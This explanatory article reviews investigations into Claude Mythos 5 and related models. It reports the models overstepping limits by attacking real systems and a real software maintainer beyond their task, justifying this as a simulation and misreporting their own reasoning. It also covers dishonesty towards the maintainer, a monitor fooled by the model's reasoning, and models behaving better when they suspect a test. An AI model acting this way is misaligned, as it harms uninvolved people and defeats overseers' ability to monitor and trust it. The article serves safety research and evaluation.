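Most of Anthropic's tests concerned Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of these cases. Anthropic collected the outputs that Mythos 5 received from the systems it used, and showed each one by itself to a separate instance of the model. These instances read 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such a sign only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and did not address whether the system was real the other 27%.

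Anthropic made the same comparison for an internal research model of similar ability, which had spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) debating whether its surroundings were real. Separate instances judged that 66% of the evidence from that debate pointed to the real internet. During the debate, the model had judged that 31% pointed to the real internet, 38% pointed to a simulation and 24% was ambiguous. This comparison is fairer because the research model was weighing the question. Mythos 5 was working on its task, and a passing reference to "the sim" doesn't show how it would have rated an output if someone had asked.

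Some of the gap could be legitimate updating, because the separate instances had not seen the instruction that the setting was simulated. If an output is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation, a reader who starts at even odds should become 80% sure that the system is real. A model that starts out 99% sure of a simulation, because its instructions said so, should put that chance at only 4%.

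But after five independent outputs of this kind, even this model should put the chance that it is on the real internet at 91%, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The model could avoid this conclusion only by supposing that the simulation was complete enough to produce the same outputs as the real internet. Every likelihood ratio would then be 1, and no amount of realistic output would change its estimate. The research model did decide that it was inside a full replica of the internet. Security exercises often include realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July, but a replica of the whole internet is much less plausible.

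Besides lacking the instruction, the separate instances had no task to finish and no record of earlier actions, so the gap can't be attributed to the goal alone. A better control would give them the same instruction and earlier outputs, but no task.

### Answers that changed with the question

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later, the figure was around 15%, and it was near zero during the most harmful step. Trust in the instructions can't explain this fall, because the model was gathering evidence against them.

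Motive doesn't explain every change in the answers. When a transcript grows too long, the system replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction. Admissions of possible harm fell after the first compaction, then rose from near zero to about 40% after the second, though the task was the same. The wording of the summaries may therefore have affected the answers a good deal.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Some answers must therefore have depended on who the model was told would read them, which suggests some insincerity. But the promise of privacy may also have encouraged the model to mention remote possibilities, and most of the private answers still acknowledged no harm.

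Another exchange comes closer to the fixed-evidence test. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, usually as a hedge such as "10%", Anthropic asked why it was continuing, which gave it no new information about the systems. In 56% of cases the model withdrew its admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one case it cut its estimate from 5% to 1–2% or less and called the first figure a lazy hedge. The first figure may have been careless, but if carelessness alone explained the revisions, we would expect the model to raise its estimates about as often as it lowered them.

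### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

Next, Anthropic edited the transcript and let Mythos 5 continue from there. When the edits added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before.

This could mean that the model didn't care whether the target was real, but a model that writes that a system "might be real" could also still think this unlikely. Beliefs change actions only when they cross a threshold, as with the machine operator in the first section. If the model's estimate rose from 1% to 10%, and it would stop only above 50%, its behaviour would stay the same. Such a high threshold would be reckless when a mistake could harm strangers, but the fault would be in how the model weighs harm rather than in its belief.

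Anthropic then stated outright, in an added line, that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading this, Mythos 5 never took the harmful step by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A completely indifferent model would have carried on, but a model that had known the truth all along might also have stopped, because it had lost its excuse even though it had learned nothing new. The result fits Kunda's view that people keep a convenient belief only while they can make a reasonable case for it.

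Believing that its target was simulated was convenient for the research model because it gave the model a reason to continue. When Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

The convenient belief of Claude Opus 4.7, an older model in one of the other cases, was that it had permission. In 89% of its answers it said that its target was a real company, but in 75% it said that it was authorised to be there. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. A notice denying access cut the share of runs in which it engaged with the target from 69% to 23%, whereas further evidence that the company was real made no difference.

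Even if its beliefs weren't distorted, Opus 4.7 had reason to stop, because on average it gave a 25% probability that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

### Momentum

Mythos 5 also had difficulty changing course. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between reading it and reaching a harmful action:

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
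|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A model can keep repeating a belief without wanting it to be true. Language models continue text, and by the end of the run Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated more than 200 times, which made it likely to do so again. Recent text also strongly affected the research model. In the original run, it eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Starting its reasoning with a statement that the company was real raised this to 100%, while starting with a statement that the internet was simulated lowered it to zero.

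Momentum and motive can also combine. If a model treats each convenient reading as settled, its errors build up as in Caplin and Leahy's flow model. To separate momentum from motive, researchers could write an inconvenient conclusion into the transcript and see how long the model sticks to it. A model driven only by momentum should keep repeating the conclusion, while one that is also motivated should abandon it sooner than it would a convenient one.

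### What the activations add

Anthropic used two tools to look for hidden doubts in Mythos 5's activations. One measures how closely an activation resembles the activations that usually come before a particular word. Where the model described its surroundings as simulated, this tool registered words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a short description in ordinary language. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation during 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the descriptions indicated that something was real. The descriptions also contained stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model had said its actions were harmless.

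Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, and they are weak evidence that the model privately knew the truth. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. Some described a "real" web page loading, but "real" may only mean that the page worked. The signs of rationalisation are also weak evidence, because a model writing an argument for continuing will have activations that resemble "building a justification for continuing" even if it believes the argument.

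### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given the models internet access, so the false assurance in Anthropic's prompts was presumably absent. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the Institute's researchers couldn't say at first how far Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional test.

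On 23 October, the Institute published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, with an AI system standing in for the internet. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the software maintainer it was targeting was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

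These results make trust in the original instructions an unlikely explanation. They are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that unambiguous evidence stopped the model, but Anthropic put its statement directly before the next action, while the Institute's additions were part of a long summary. Momentum could explain why the results differed.

The gap between answers and actions also makes it unclear which belief the model held. A direct question may make a model consider something it ignores while working. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, the written reasoning contains no belief about harm that the goal could have distorted. The goal may instead have kept the model from considering harm. Anthropic similarly found that after Mythos 5 reached the internet, it never systematically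 tested whether its surroundings were real.

When the Institute did ask whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave bad arguments, of which Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and took this as a sign that the maintainer was a character planted in the test. Many human programmers keep such files, so this is very weak evidence. In 34% of its answers, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, which assumes that targeting the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation, though the model itself came out in June 2026.

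All of the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as evidence of motivated reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the maintainer was real. A model that reasoned badly for any reason would tend to conclude "simulated", while a model that concluded "real" had good arguments available. A stronger test would include cases where the convenient answer is "real", such as a task that counts only if the model completes it on a live system. If the bad arguments in those cases supported "real", motive would be the likely explanation.

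Järviniemi and colleagues also report that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain these arguments. As its work continued, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, without new evidence. This matches the trend in Anthropic's own case.

Anthropic published its assessment of the Institute's case the same day. It called the model's behaviour towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). That judgement is about the model deceiving someone else, which it could have done with or without deceiving itself.

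METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, will review both sets of cases. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and the Institute is also sharing its transcripts.

### Giving the model a way out

Almost all of these tests varied the evidence, the question or the model's recent text, but not the goal. Anthropic came closest when it changed the research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. From the later point where it had debated whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

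Having a way out weakened the model's motive to believe it was in a simulation, but Anthropic reports only whether the model left, not whether it interpreted the evidence differently. A follow-up test could offer the exit and then ask the model to interpret the same outputs. If its interpretations moved closer to those of the separate instances, the need to finish the task would be the likely cause of the bias.

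The fourth case that Anthropic found, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, suggests that a model can form a convenient belief without a strong wish to finish its task. The model tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping. It still treated outside systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. Trust in the set-up may explain more of the error here, though a belief that let the model continue was still somewhat useful to it because it couldn't stop.

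### Anthropic's search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Automated classifiers flagged mild forms, such as finding a loophole in an instruction, in a few per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. Anthropic concludes that its training tasks don't directly reward such reasoning.

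This is weaker evidence than it appears. The classifier flagged episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The rate would also have fallen if training had taught the model to overlook constraints. Howe and Carroll's training did increase motivated reasoning, but they rewarded one preference consistently, while Anthropic's training covers many kinds of tasks.

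In a rarer pattern that more closely resembles the accidents, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions as taking place in a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes, mostly in computer tasks where a fault made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that these tasks were simulated, since the websites were imitations. Anthropic suggests that training on so many simulations may have led its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

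A model's assumption that it is in a simulation needn't be a motivated belief. If 99% of the settings it has encountered were simulated, it is reasonable for it to start out 99% sure that the next one is too, though enough contrary evidence should overcome that assumption. But a model shouldn't learn that anything is permissible in a simulation, because it would then have a motive to conclude that it is in one.

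Anthropic's clearest evidence about training comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that began from the same earlier training. Anthropic then trained one of them on additional tasks that were impossible by design, rewarding it only for accepting failure. In 12 new simulated scenarios kept separate from training, a grading model scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The model they both started from averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained on the additional tasks averaged 2.8.

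We would expect this if biased reasoning helps a model avoid admitting failure, because the extra tasks rewarded admitting failure. But the extra tasks may also have taught general caution, and the score measures what a model writes rather than what it believes. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now calls that decision a mistake.

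Convincing but biased reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that check it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original case when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it could not. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A training process that relied on such a monitor would reward this kind of reasoning.

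### Newer models

Anthropic's later models did better on the 12 scenarios, and usually took harmful actions less often in simulated versions of the accidents:

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation | Reached the last stage of an attack in the Institute's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.7 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% | 60% |
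| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was by far the most harmful of these models, but its reasoning scored slightly better than that of Opus 4.8. Biased reasoning therefore can't be the only reason Mythos 5 was more harmful. In the Institute's simulations, Opus 4.8 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, so what each model was able to do may explain some of the difference.

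The real improvement may also be somewhat smaller than the scores suggest. Anthropic built the 12 scenarios to draw out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models, so they target those models' weaknesses, and a newer model could have different ones.

Newer models also recognised bias more often. When Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the older models' transcripts and asked about the reasoning, they acknowledged bias almost every time, while Mythos 5 did so for its own transcript only about 23% of the time. But the newer models hadn't taken the actions in question, and it may be easier to acknowledge a fault in someone else's work.

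XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic gives more credit to improved training. The Institute points out that the newer Claude models much more often suspected that someone was testing whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that suspects such a test has a reason to behave well even if its reasoning would be just as biased in a real task.

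Simulations can also make it hard to tell whether a belief is motivated. In Anthropic's version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model can reach a correct conclusion because it is convenient or because the evidence supports it, and may behave the same way in both cases.
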